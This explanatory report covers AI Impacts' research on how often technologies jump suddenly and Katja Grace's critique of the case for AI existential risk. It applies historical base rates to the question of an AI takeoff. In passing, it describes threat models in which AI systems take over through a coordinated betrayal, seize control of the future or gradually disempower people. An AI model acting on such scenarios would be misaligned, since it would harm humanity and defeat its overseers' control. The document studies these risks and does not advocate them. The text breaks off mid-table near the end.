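# How AI safety researchers received AI Impacts' work on sudden technological progress and on the case for AI existential risk

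## AI Impacts and the two beliefs it questioned

AI Impacts is a small research project in Berkeley, California, that tries to work out how artificial intelligence (AI) will develop and what will follow once it matches human ability. Katja Grace and Paul Christiano founded it in 2014, according to the AI Impacts wiki. In two works, it questioned beliefs that were common in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from causing severe harm. One was a 2015–2020 study of sudden jumps in the history of technology, and the other was Grace's 2022 list of sixteen weaknesses in the basic argument that superhuman AI threatens human existence.

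Both works concern existential risk (x-risk), the chance that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses most of the value its future could have had. Permanent rule by machines indifferent to human welfare would be an existential catastrophe even if some people survived. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people and left the rest to rebuild would be terrible but not existential.

### The people and their place in the field

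Grace, the project's lead researcher, has a background in philosophy, economics and human ecology, according to AI Impacts' staff page. In *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, a 2021 podcast interview, she told Filan that large questions, such as whether AI might drive humanity extinct, are usually too hard to answer directly. The group therefore splits them into smaller and smaller questions until it reaches ones a researcher can look up. One such question was whether fairly good cotton gins existed just before Eli Whitney's.

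Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo were the other primary authors of AI Impacts' study of sudden technological progress, *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). Korzekwa still worked at AI Impacts full-time in October 2023. Kokotajlo later led the writing of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress speeds up drastically, so working on the study did not commit its authors to expecting a slow transition.

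AI Impacts has long been based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded and whose staff have warned of superhuman AI since the 2000s. In *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, Hsu (2015) described the group's founders as researchers from MIRI and the University of California, Berkeley. In *Using History to Chart the Future of AI*, Davey (2017) introduced Grace simply as a MIRI researcher. In late November 2026 AI Impacts still listed MIRI as its base, and its donors make their checks out to MIRI.

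AI Impacts' funding came from the same circle. Elon Musk paid for a round of AI safety grants, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, chose the recipients. Grace's project received $49,310, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Impacts* (2023), and the project summary included the search for sudden jumps in other technologies. By July 2022 the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given over $450,000, Open Philanthropy over $180,000 and Effective Altruism Funds $75,000, according to the EA Forum's *AI Impacts* entry. AI Impacts also names the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed, among its earlier supporters.

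Grace publishes on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky started, and on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that funds much AI safety work. Safety researchers debate one another on both sites. *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) was posted on the Effective Altruism Forum two days after it appeared on AI Impacts' blog, and a commenter on the forum soon questioned the survey's response rate.

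Because of these ties, Grace and the others had no obvious professional reason to play down a danger that their hosts and funders existed to fight, so their doubts deserve more weight than the same doubts from a company that sells AI. But the ties also make mentions of their work weaker evidence that it persuaded anyone, since a colleague in the next office may link to a page out of friendship or convenience.

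The founders were not sceptical about the danger as a whole, either. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, September 2026) reported that Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

### A sudden jump near human level

Safety researchers use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A takeoff is fast if it lasts months instead of decades, and sudden if a large part of the progress happens in a single step. If AI models improved a little every week for a year and ended far beyond human ability, the takeoff would be fast but not sudden. AI Impacts uses "discontinuity" to mean a single advance far above what the past trend predicted, and measures its size in years of progress at the earlier rate.

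The first belief that AI Impacts questioned was that AI capability would jump in this way near human level. Davey gives a common reason for expecting such a jump, which is that a new algorithm needs no factory, so in principle one lucky idea could change what AI can do almost at once. Grace distinguished a jump from an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research, the improved systems do it better, and progress accelerates. A jump might set off an intelligence explosion, or it might matter without one.

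It is hard to say how many safety researchers held the belief. Grace told Filan that people often expect AI to pass rapidly from mediocre human ability to superhuman ability, and that they think narrower systems have already done so. Her counterexample was chess, where programs began at about amateur level and took roughly fifty years to surpass the best humans. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from outside AI Impacts, says that AI risk scenarios usually portray a relatively sudden loss of control, whether from a sudden increase in capability or from a coordinated betrayal by AI systems. But both Grace and Kulveit's group were describing a view they wanted to correct, which gave them some reason to make it look more uniform than it is.

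If one developer's system jumps ahead by what would have been decades of progress, that developer, or the system itself, may hold an advantage that nobody can counter. If AI instead improves in small steps, the leading developer is only slightly ahead, and rivals and governments have time to respond. A jump would also leave less time to correct mistakes, because engineers usually find a technology's faults while it is still weak enough for people to survive them. AI Impacts added that if a jump is likely, studying warning signs and preparation is more useful than estimating when current trends will reach human level.

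To test the belief, the group looked for a base rate, which is how often something happens in a class of comparable cases. It serves as a starting estimate for a new case. For example, an insurer who knows only a new driver's age starts with the accident rate for that age. Similarly, if sudden jumps are rare across technologies, a forecaster should start by doubting that AI will have one, and then ask for evidence that AI is different.

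### Probable catastrophe

The second belief was that superhuman AI would very probably end in catastrophe. The argument behind it, which Grace calls the basic case, is that superhuman AI systems will have goals, that those goals will be bad by human standards, and that systems that capable will take control of the future and pursue their goals.

Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, describe a closely related argument and name four people who have discussed it favorably: Christiano, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy. All four have ties to AI Impacts, so it was disagreeing with people close to it. Christiano co-founded it, Yudkowsky co-founded the institute that houses it, and Bostrom and Cotra worked at organisations that funded it.

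Someone can discuss an argument favorably without thinking catastrophe very likely, though, and Young was only 80 percent confident that each person had endorsed the argument at the time of the quotation. MIRI holds the strongest version of the belief, and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work there, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the expert groups that Grace and Young mention, which include AI researchers and professional forecasters, typical median estimates for extinction or similar disempowerment run from 0.4 to 5 percent. "Very probably" is therefore the view of only part of the field. This makes changed minds harder to look for, because a researcher who already put the risk at 10 percent could accept most of Grace's objections and have little reason to change that estimate, which may already assume that the argument has that many gaps.

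The two beliefs support each other, but the second can be true without the first. Kulveit and colleagues argue that incremental improvements in AI could permanently disempower people, even if AI systems never coordinate to seize power. They argue that economies and states have served human interests partly because they needed human participation, and that AI would remove this need. Evidence against sudden jumps therefore doesn't count against this route to catastrophe.

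### From the 2015 bounties to 2026

AI Impacts first published its page on technological jumps on February 2, 2015. By September the page listed two large cases, nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors, and the group was offering money for more. Hsu reported two bounties. The first was $50 to $500 for a strong historical example of abrupt progress, submitted as a paragraph with sources and ideally at least one series of measurements over time. The second was $20 to $100 for an example of a person acting to prevent a risk at least fifteen years away, and required only a sentence with a citation.

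AI Impacts later thanked four entrants by name, including Finan Adamson, who is also on its list of past contributors. Another researcher, Nuño Sempere, independently investigated ship sizes and the time it takes to travel around the world. Paying people to find striking jumps is a good way to collect examples, but the group acknowledged that it doesn't reliably show how common they are.

Grace's reading of the evidence changed as cases came in. In 2017 she told Davey that big jumps were "fairly rare" and should not be expected by default. In 2018 AI Impacts published "Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI", a page that listed arguments for expecting a jump and gave a counterargument to each where the group could think of one. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Grace told Filan that the page was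 among the closest the group had come to addressing a high-level question, and that other people had said they found it particularly useful.

AI Impacts last substantially updated its study of jumps in technological progress on April 12, 2020. By then the researchers had found ten events that each clearly produced more than a century's worth of progress at once. Grace wrote that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common.

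In 2022, Grace turned from the pace of AI to its danger in "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case". Her next major essay, "Let's think about slowing down AI", which AI Impacts posted that December, is evidence against reading the list as a claim that AI is safe. In August 2024, Grace and Nathan Young published ten arguments for AI risk, most of them as numbered premises followed by selected counterarguments. Several do not depend on AI having goals of its own. For example, one is that AI could speed up the development of other dangerous technologies, and another is that competition could leave every party worse off. A month later, they reported on an informal survey that presented 500 people with an argument for AI risk.

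The project has since shrunk. In October 2023 the AI Impacts wiki listed four full-time staff. By late November 2026 all four were on its list of eighteen past contributors, and the only people left were Grace, the sole researcher, and two people in support roles. The group's recent posts are mostly about its survey of AI researchers, which Grace has run four times since 2016. In October 2025 she wrote that the results of the 2024 round were coming soon, and in April 2026 that was still the newest post on the AI Impacts blog.

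### Four grades of uptake

Other researchers engaged with this work at four levels: they cited it, replied to it, adopted its vocabulary, or changed an estimate because of it.

A citation is weak evidence of influence, because a writer who already expects gradual progress can link to the study for support without learning anything from it. AI Impacts' page format makes this unusually easy. Grace told Filan that each page opens with a takeaway, so that readers can use it and read the rest only if they are curious.

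A reply takes more effort, because the critic has to pick out a particular claim and say what is wrong with it, which normally requires reading past the summary. Replies show that people are debating a work, but not that it changed anyone's mind, since a critic may reject the work and carry on as before.

Adopting AI Impacts' terms counts for more than replying to its work, although it is harder to trace. Terms last longer than a single exchange and can shape how a researcher sees the question, as when someone starts to measure jumps in years of earlier progress in work on a different topic. People were talking about takeoff and discontinuity before 2015, so only the group's more specific terms and measures can serve as evidence. Even then, a researcher can adopt a measure without changing their earlier estimate.

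A changed estimate is the strongest evidence, and it is close to the standard Grace set for the group's own work. When Filan asked her what made a research question important, she said it was how much the result might change the group's considered views on the larger questions. The clearest case would be a researcher who published a probability before reading the work, published a different one afterwards, and named the work as the reason. Unless the researcher named the work, the cause would be a guess, because AI has advanced so much since 2020 that forecasters have had many other reasons to revise their numbers. It would be a mistake to attribute the kind of alarm that Chivers reported from Christiano to the group's findings about bridges and cotton gins.

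## How AI Impacts measured jumps in technological progress, and what it found

To find a base rate for sudden jumps, AI Impacts had to compare advances as different as a pyramid and a superconductor. It did this by measuring each advance in years of progress at the earlier rate.

### From a suspected jump to a number of years

The researchers first gathered about ninety suspected jumps, according to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. Many came from the bounties, personal messages, and answers to questions on Facebook and Quora. Others came from searching Google Images for graphs that rose abruptly. In December 2019 the group still had about fifty suggestions that it had not looked into or had not finished investigating, and it had found no relevant data for many of them.

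Next, the researchers chose a metric to follow over time. If someone reported that fishing hooks became radically stronger in 1997, the obvious metric would be hook strength, but the researchers might also look up what fishing hooks cost per year or how many fish a single hook could catch. The choice matters because an invention can be a jump on one metric and an ordinary step on another. The available data often determined which metric they used. They also avoided metrics that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.

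They then estimated a past rate of progress at each data point that had at least two earlier points. They decided whether the trend so far looked linear (the same amount every year) or exponential (the same percentage every year), and how far back it went. The past rate was the average rate between the first and last points of that period. In ambiguous cases they leaned towards exponential, and they did not usually search for curves that fitted better than these two.

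The size of a jump follows from that rate:

Jump in years = (new value − expected value) ÷ past rate per year

The expected value is where the technology would have stood on that date if the trend had continued from the last data point. In AI Impacts' example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago, had been improving by 2 units a year, and is now at 800. At that rate, it would now be at 610. The actual value is 190 units higher, which is 95 years of progress at 2 units a year, so this is a 95-year discontinuity.

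On an exponential trend, the same calculation uses doublings. If a quantity has been doubling every ten years and then doubles three times in one decade, it is two doublings ahead, a jump of 20 years. The formula accounts for the years that passed, so a field that makes no progress for a century and then makes a century's expected progress at once scores zero.

A slow past trend makes any advance look bigger, because AI Impacts measures advances in years of progress at the previous rate. It counts a balloon that rose to 4,000 metres in 1784 as 1,032 years of progress in altitude. In 1957, pellets got 864,000 kilometres from Earth within a day, but they count for only 35 years because the altitude record was already rising so fast.

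Finally, a researcher judged whether each jump was robust. For example, Columbus's second voyage was so much faster than his first that the formula makes it a 1,465-year jump in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. But AI Impacts thinks the reasons were probably not technological. The crew had experience by then, Columbus was aiming for a place he knew existed, and the first crossing may have been unusually slow. Two obscure cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, also score over a thousand years each, but the researchers suspected this was only because they lacked data on earlier gins.

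No formula determines whether a jump is robust. Grace (2020) acknowledges in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the labels reflect one person's judgment. That judgment has a large effect on the results, since 25 of the 39 jumps that measured a century or more were not labeled robust.

### What the researchers counted

AI Impacts measured 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. In 20 of the trends, it found at least one discontinuity of ten years or more. It found 88 such discontinuities, from 63 separate events. Thirty-nine of the discontinuities were large, 20 were robust, and 14 were both.

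Ten events produced those 14, because one event can count in several trends. The Pyramid of Djoser counts three times, since the researchers tracked three records for tall structures that coincided in antiquity. The steamship *Great Eastern* and the first non-stop transatlantic flight count twice each.

| Year | Event | Metric | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
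| 1858 | SS *Great Eastern* | Ship size | about 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun, a German long-range cannon | Altitude | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of passengers and of military payloads across the Atlantic | 351 |
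| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive energy per weight | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | First intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of military payloads across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| 1987 | The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Some of these figures depend on a narrow metric. The telegraph entries, for example, are for a 140-character message. The first cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for any message over about 1,400 words. On a metric for long messages, the 2,085-year jump might disappear.

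Grace had corrected so many errors in the data that she assumed more remained, but she wrote that she would be surprised if the list of ten gained or lost more than three entries.

### Nuclear weapons

The metric for explosives is the weight of TNT needed to match a given weight of the explosive. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half as powerful as TNT to about twice as powerful. Fat Man, the Nagasaki bomb, was around 4,500 times as powerful.

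Grace (2015), in *The Biggest Technological Leaps*, converted the jump from nuclear weapons into years of progress at the earlier rate. Explosive power per weight had doubled less than twice in 1,100 years, then doubled more than eleven times at once. At over 550 years per doubling, eleven doublings would have taken more than 6,000 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* later put the jump at about 7,000 years. The estimate is still over 3,000 years with a linear trend or without the early gunpowder figure, so the finding of a large jump doesn't depend on a generous choice of curve.

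AI Impacts thought that the energy involved was a more direct cause of the jump than the chain reaction, which many people credit and which needs a minimum mass of material to run. In *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, Grace (2015) writes that nuclear energy is typically about 100,000 times as concentrated by weight as chemical energy, and that even the weakest nuclear source is about a thousand times as concentrated as the strongest chemical one. Gradual improvements to explosives could not have filled that gap. The Manhattan Project also cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before, and by the time physicists understood that such a bomb was possible, it was already worth building on a huge scale.

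The first nuclear bombs were not clearly cheaper than TNT for the same explosive power. AI Impacts estimated that one more early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars. The nine bombs built by the end of the 1946 tests cost an average of about $111,000 per ton when development costs are included. TNT had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920.

This comparison is rough because the TNT price covers only the explosive, not the rest of a conventional bomb. The researchers also had too few prices to work out a past trend, so they could not calculate a jump in cost-effectiveness and could say only that they found no sign of one. Cost mattered to them because some theories that predict gradual progress apply much better to value for money than to energy per weight. But explosive power per dollar leaves out much of the bomb's importance, such as the ability of a single aircraft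 to destroy a city. A commenter on the LessWrong post *observed patterns around major technological advancements* objected to the measure.

### The first non-stop transatlantic flight

For about eighty years before the First World War ended, passenger liners broke the Atlantic crossing speed record by small margins. In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in around 16 hours. They averaged 106 knots, about four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts measures this as a 351-year jump.

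Aeroplanes did not suddenly become fast in 1919. According to Grace, the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour in 1903, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a discontinuity. Even that overstates its lead, because it compares the aeroplane's top speed with the liner's average over a whole crossing.

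Early aeroplanes could fly only hundreds of feet, and crossing the Atlantic required flying about 1,600 miles. Aeroplanes became faster as their range grew, but these gains in speed didn't appear in the transatlantic record until an aeroplane could make the crossing. Sixteen years of gains then appeared in the record at once.

The flight speed records support this explanation. AI Impacts found only one jump of more than ten years in the records from 1903 to 1976, a 19-year jump in 1956. So the same aircraft form a fairly smooth trend on one metric and a very abrupt one on another.

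The intercontinental missile of 1957 is a similar case. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it has to start very fast to go far. By Grace's rough calculation, crossing the Atlantic takes about 7,000 knots, many times the speed of any aeroplane that had done it, so the first missile with enough range was certain to break the speed record by a huge margin. Grace points out that someone who had followed the speed of rockets could have predicted this jump. Steady progress can thus produce a sudden result that a forecaster who watches only the final metric will fail to predict.

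### The *Great Eastern*

The English engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the *Great Eastern*, a passenger steamship launched in 1858. It was about six times as large by volume as any other ship afloat. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size*, it was a 416-year jump in tonnage (an old measure of cargo capacity) and a 407-year jump in weight.

The group had no long record of the world's largest ships, so these figures compare the *Great Eastern* with the Royal Navy's biggest warships. This is a reasonable substitute, because three years earlier the largest ship in the world was only about 4 percent bigger than the navy's largest.

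The choice of curve is a more serious problem. The figure of about 400 years assumes that ship size was growing exponentially. The navy's ships fit a hyperbola better, a curve whose percentage growth keeps rising until it reaches infinity on a particular date, which for tonnage was about 1869. On this curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 years ahead of the trend in tonnage and 13 in weight.

That is close to the largest jump the hyperbola allows, because it predicts ships of unlimited size by 1869, so no ship launched in 1858 could be more than 11 years early. The hyperbola does remove every jump of ten years or more from the navy's own records, where the usual method finds eleven in tonnage and six in weight. But it soon failed as a forecast, because no ship exceeded the *Great Eastern* even in length until 1899. The 400-year figure is therefore very uncertain, but the ship was clearly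 an outlier.

The Great Eastern was a commercial failure. Brunel had designed it for voyages to the Far East, but there was never enough demand to fill its cargo holds. Its owners sold it after years of losses, and it later laid the second transatlantic telegraph cable. Grace wrote that, as far as she could tell, the ship existed because Brunel thought it would be good. The jump in size was possible partly because he was willing to build something that made little economic sense.

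### Sempere's ships and circumnavigations

Sempere (2019), in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, examined the same ship using different data on the lengths of passenger ships and large sailing ships. He estimated the discontinuity at about 40 years, a tenth of AI Impacts' figure.

The two results don't conflict. Sempere counted the 41 years until a ship longer than the *Great Eastern* appeared, whereas AI Impacts counted how many years it would have taken to reach the ship's size at the earlier rate of progress. They also measured size differently. The *Great Eastern* was not quite twice as long as the ships before it, but a ship that is nearly twice as long, wide and deep has about six times the volume. AI Impacts learned of his work only after finishing its own and did not check his data.

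Sempere also studied how long it takes to travel around the world, and found four jumps. He calculated each one using both a linear and an exponential trend.

| Year | What changed | Linear trend | Exponential trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1586 | Later voyagers followed the first two explorers | 203 years | 240 years |
| 1870 | Liners and trains replaced big expeditions | 740 years | 1,986 years |
| 1931 | Aircraft replaced ships | 11 years | 40.5 years |
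| 1961 | Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth | 1 year | 27.5 years |

Gagarin's flight is a discontinuity if the earlier trend is exponential, but almost exactly on schedule if the trend is linear. The linear trend is less believable, since it would eventually predict negative travel times. Sempere's data are good only from 1870 to 1961, and he was most confident about the jump in 1931.

He looked more briefly at yacht races and at transatlantic sailing and liner records from 1833 to 1952, and saw no jumps. This roughly matches AI Impacts' own data, in which the only jump from the age of liners is a ten-year one in 1884.

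Sempere's work is useful for checking individual cases. It is less useful for checking how common jumps are, because he took the project from AI Impacts' list of research ideas, and people in a Facebook group had suggested the *Great Eastern* to him. He warned that they had brought it up because it was surprising, which made it hard to infer base rates.

### Famous inventions that were not jumps

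Several celebrated advances were only small jumps over earlier trends. One is AlexNet, the image-recognition program whose success in 2012 helped start the boom in neural networks. In ImageNet, an annual contest in labelling images, it got 16.4 percent wrong, when no other team had yet got less than 25 percent wrong. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts it only three to six years ahead of the trend, depending on how one measures errors. The six-year figure comes from a scale that gives more credit for improvements when error rates are already low, because going from 2 percent wrong to 1 is harder than going from 50 to 49.

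The contest had run only twice before, though, so the past rate comes from the change between two years. That change shows that image recognition was already improving quickly, but it is weak evidence of what a longer trend would have predicted.

The evidence from chess is much better. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses ratings from a Swedish association that plays chess programs against one another. Between 1984 and 2018, the best program's rating rose in almost a straight line, with no jump of ten years. The largest jump was four years, in 2008, when a strong new program called Deep Rybka 3 took the lead. Part of that jump came from a change in the test, because the association moved some programs to faster computers that year.

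These were the only two AI trends in the investigation, and Grace noted that two isn't very many.

Outside AI, the researchers found no jumps of ten years in the performance of particle accelerators or the capacity of transatlantic cables. Penicillin produced no such jump in American syphilis deaths, which began their fastest fall slightly before the drug could have been widely used. The earlier treatment was already fairly effective, though apparently much more unpleasant. Eli Whitney's cotton gin produced a jump of perhaps 10 to 25 years in cotton cleaned per worker per day, but Grace did not consider that jump robust.

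An invention can therefore be very important without being a discontinuity, either because progress was already fast or because the metric did not measure the invention's main benefit.

### Rare by the year, common by the trend

Whether jumps are rare depends on what one counts. Large robust jumps happened in about 0.1 percent of the years in an average trend and made up 1.4 percent of the new data points. But they accounted for 14 percent of total progress, and 32 percent of the trends had at least one.

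These figures are consistent because many of the trends cover centuries. If a trend has a 0.1 percent chance of a jump each year, independently of other years, it has about a one-in-four chance of at least one jump in 300 years. Since each large jump equals at least a century of progress, a few of them can account for much of a trend's total progress. In the 12 trends that had large jumps, those jumps made up 38 percent of the total progress.

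The 0.1 percent figure is the relevant one for predicting whether a technology will jump next year. The 14 percent figure, which is 140 times as high, is more relevant to whether a technology will reach a particular level in a jump, because it is the share of the distance that jumps covered. Grace reads it this way too. This second question is closer to the one about AI, where the concern is how it will pass human level.

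When the researchers instead pooled every year of every trend, they found that discontinuities occurred at a rate of about 0.02 percent a year. They warned that this figure depends heavily on how many of the thousands of early years with poor data one includes.

### How the choice of trends affects the figures

The researchers chose trends that they thought were likely to contain jumps, so the 32 percent overestimates how common jumps are in technological trends generally. AI Impacts says that its figures are at most a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends. The bound is loose partly because the group followed some trends for only a short time and may have missed jumps outside that period.

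Sempere used something closer to a random sample in another LessWrong post, *a prior for technological discontinuities*. He sorted 50 technologies by judgment and estimated that 8 to 24 percent had "big" discontinuities. His estimate is compatible with the upper bound but can't confirm it, because he used a different definition.

Most of the 88 discontinuities also come from one kind of trend. AI Impacts classed 16 of the 38 trends as "product features", meaning qualities that are good to have but are not the product's main purpose, such as a ship's size. These 16 trends contain 73 of the discontinuities. Six other trends measured roughly what a product is for, such as how much cotton a worker can clean in a day, and contain only two discontinuities, neither large.

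One likely reason is that people don't usually try to improve a feature as fast as they can. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, compared with about one mile for an earlier German gun, but it was inaccurate, carried a small payload and wore out its barrel quickly. It was meant to frighten Parisians. Grace suggested that engineers may have been able to build such a gun for some time but had no good reason to. If so, the jump came from a change in what an army wanted.

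Some of the trends also overlap. Four closely related records for tall structures and buildings each contain five to eight discontinuities, and two measures of the same navy's ships contain another seventeen. These six trends account for at least 37 of the 88 discontinuities, so the total is less informative than the ten events. Even those ten include three that concern crossing the Atlantic quickly with a message, a passenger or a weapon within a single century, plus the missile of 1957.

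### Why Grace changed her mind

In January 2015 Grace called jumps like the one from nuclear weapons "historical exceptions". Three years later, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* still described an "extremely low base rate", after the group had verified around five examples. In 2020 Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common.

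She gave two reasons. Early on, many of the suggested jumps had turned out to be gradual, and few promising suggestions were left, which she took as a sign that few jumps existed. But better suggestions arrived later, and the researchers found many jumps where they weren't especially looking for them. She concluded that the search had been ineffective, so its early failures were weaker evidence of how common jumps are.

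Her other reason was that the systematic method had found many jumps that don't look remarkable on a graph. She did not consider these jumps robust and was unsure how important they are. They are weak grounds for a revision, because a messy trend will produce some jumps by chance. For example, the researchers had only one figure for book production every fifty or hundred years, so it is not surprising if a figure is sometimes a century ahead of the best-fitting curve. The argument about the search is stronger, since it also applies to the ten clear cases.

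### Jumps and faster growth

Grace also noticed that jumps tend to occur when the pace of progress changes. The rate of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one of the changes coincided with a jump. If the link is real, a jump is a warning that more fast progress may follow.

Superconductors are a clear example. The record temperature rose by 0.41 degrees a year before 1987, and by 5.7 degrees a year from YBa2Cu3O7 onwards. After the invention of the printing press, the number of books produced doubled every 43 years instead of every 104. The intensity of artificial light had been growing by about half a percent a year, then grew by an average of 90 percent a year for 65 years, starting around the time of a 1943 jump that Grace did not consider robust.

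Part of the link may come from the method. The researchers keep using the old rate of progress until the third data point of a faster period. Suppose a technology has been improving by 2 units a year, switches to 20 units a year, and has its next data point five years later. The 100 units it gained would have taken 50 years at the old rate, so the formula gives a 45-year discontinuity even though the gain was gradual. More frequent data would show a bend in the curve instead of a jump. Grace described the link as a quick observation that someone should check before relying on it.

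Faster growth doesn't always last, either. After the Pyramid of Djoser, the Egyptians built four more record-breaking pyramids within about a century, and the last stood 146.5 metres tall. Nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311.

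## The step from past technologies to AI

A base rate from other technologies is evidence about AI only if AI resembles them. AI Impacts addressed that question in a page on jumps around AGI, published in February 2018 while the historical study was still under way. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, the post announcing the page, Grace wrote that years of debate about jumps had changed few minds. Much of the evidence existed only in personal conversations, and she hoped writing it down would help. Christiano had the same idea at the same time and published his own account of the arguments, so a reader who came to expect gradual progress in 2018 may have got that view from either of them.

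On the page, AI Impacts argued that large jumps have an "extremely low base rate" across technologies. AGI might be an exception, so the group collected arguments that it would be, but found none convincing. It therefore saw no more reason to expect a large jump in AI than in anything else. It still called the question open, because many people who had thought about it disagreed.

The page contains eleven arguments for a jump. For most of them, the group also said what would change its mind, so readers can check the replies against later evidence.

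### Human evolution and the single algorithm

Humans are vastly more successful than other hominids in some ways, though little evolutionary time separates them. If a small change near human-level intelligence led to a sudden gain in evolution, the same might happen in AI research.

AI Impacts replied that evolution was selecting for short-term physical and social success, not for the things humans are unusually good at, and that humans may not be far ahead of their relatives in that kind of success. If evolution had selected for human-style achievement from the start, it might have produced animals with chimp-sized brains that were like humans but somewhat worse. The group also suspected that humans owe their success more to language and shared inventions than to individual brainpower. It would take the argument more seriously if individual humans turned out to be radically better than apes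 at mental tasks that evolution had plausibly been selecting for.

AI companies do select directly for useful abilities, so if the reply is right, they should produce many systems that are like humans but worse. That has happened in mathematics, though the intermediate stages passed quickly. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) recall in *On mass-produced math* that five years earlier every AI system struggled with simple grade-school word problems. djbinder (2026) points out in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that by mid-2025 the best systems had matched the world's best high-school students.

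A related argument is that intelligence may be one simple algorithm. If so, researchers might find it in a single step, which would bring enormous progress. Intelligence evolved fairly quickly, and some people think that playing the board game Go takes nearly all the mental moves that a large class of intellectual work requires. But if today's deep learning already is the algorithm, most of what remains is adding computing power, which people would usually expect to bring gradual progress.

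AI Impacts answered that people have invented many simple things before and jumps are rare, so even if simple inventions cause more jumps than complicated ones, any one of them is still unlikely to cause a jump. The group said it would find the argument compelling if there were strong reason to think intelligence is an unusually simple invention, and if very simple inventions often caused jumps. This reply depends almost entirely on the low base rate of jumps being accurate.

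### The intelligence explosion

People use their intelligence to improve many things but have so far hardly improved the human brain, whereas AI systems could improve AI. AI Impacts noted that the resulting explosion would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the last. But if the growth rate rose far enough and soon enough, people living through it might not notice the difference between the explosion and a discontinuity.

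The group replied that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast enough for long enough to dominate everything else. It wanted either a strong reason to think this loop would be unusually fast and persistent, or a quantitative model that predicted very fast growth from measured relationships.

This is the least secure of the replies. The group knew of no argument that the AI loop would be exceptional, but it added that candidate arguments probably existed because people had discussed the subject so widely. The rarity of runaway loops is a sensible starting point, but it matters less once researchers can measure the AI loop itself, for example by how much AI systems speed up the work of the people who build them.

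### Thresholds

Boats may improve gradually until one can reach the next island, at which point their value changes suddenly. AI might similarly improve in small steps until its economic value, or its ability to take over the world, increases suddenly.

AI Impacts thought that value should rise more smoothly than technical performance. Suppose guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets travel at just over 500 metres a second, and current guns reach only 100. Manufacturers will then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to make the faster gun. Buyers get a much better gun at a much higher price, so value for money barely changes even though bullet speed has jumped. The group cited nuclear weapons as some support, because their jump in performance did not clearly bring a jump in cost-effectiveness. Even if jumps in value were common, AI Impacts would find the argument only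 slightly stronger, because the argument is not specific to AI.

The reply works for buyers but is weaker for people being shot at, who care how fast the bullet is and not what it costs. It also assumes that manufacturers know about the threshold in advance. And thresholds do cause jumps in performance, as with the first transatlantic flight and the first intercontinental missile. In 2020 Grace listed how common this pattern is among the questions she still wanted to answer.

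Another argument is that AI might have a threshold of its own. Humans currently do nearly all skilled work, so a machine that goes from slightly worse than people to slightly better could take over an enormous amount of it at once. AI Impacts replied that people differ widely in skill, so there is no single level to beat, and that even compared with one person, a machine will be better at some tasks and worse at others. The group said it would reconsider if people turned out to differ very little in some mental ability that matters for all tasks.

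Recent evidence shows that AI systems' abilities are uneven, as the reply predicts. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six AI models real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two models at the top of its capability index. Yet djbinder describes AI systems as superhuman at solving open mathematical problems.

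The range of human skill has been less of a buffer in mathematics, however. AI systems matched the best high-school students in mid-2025, and on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Going from the first milestone to the second took about sixteen months, compared with roughly fifty years for a similar climb in chess.

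### The other six arguments

| Argument | Why AI might jump | Reply by AI Impacts |
|---|---|---|
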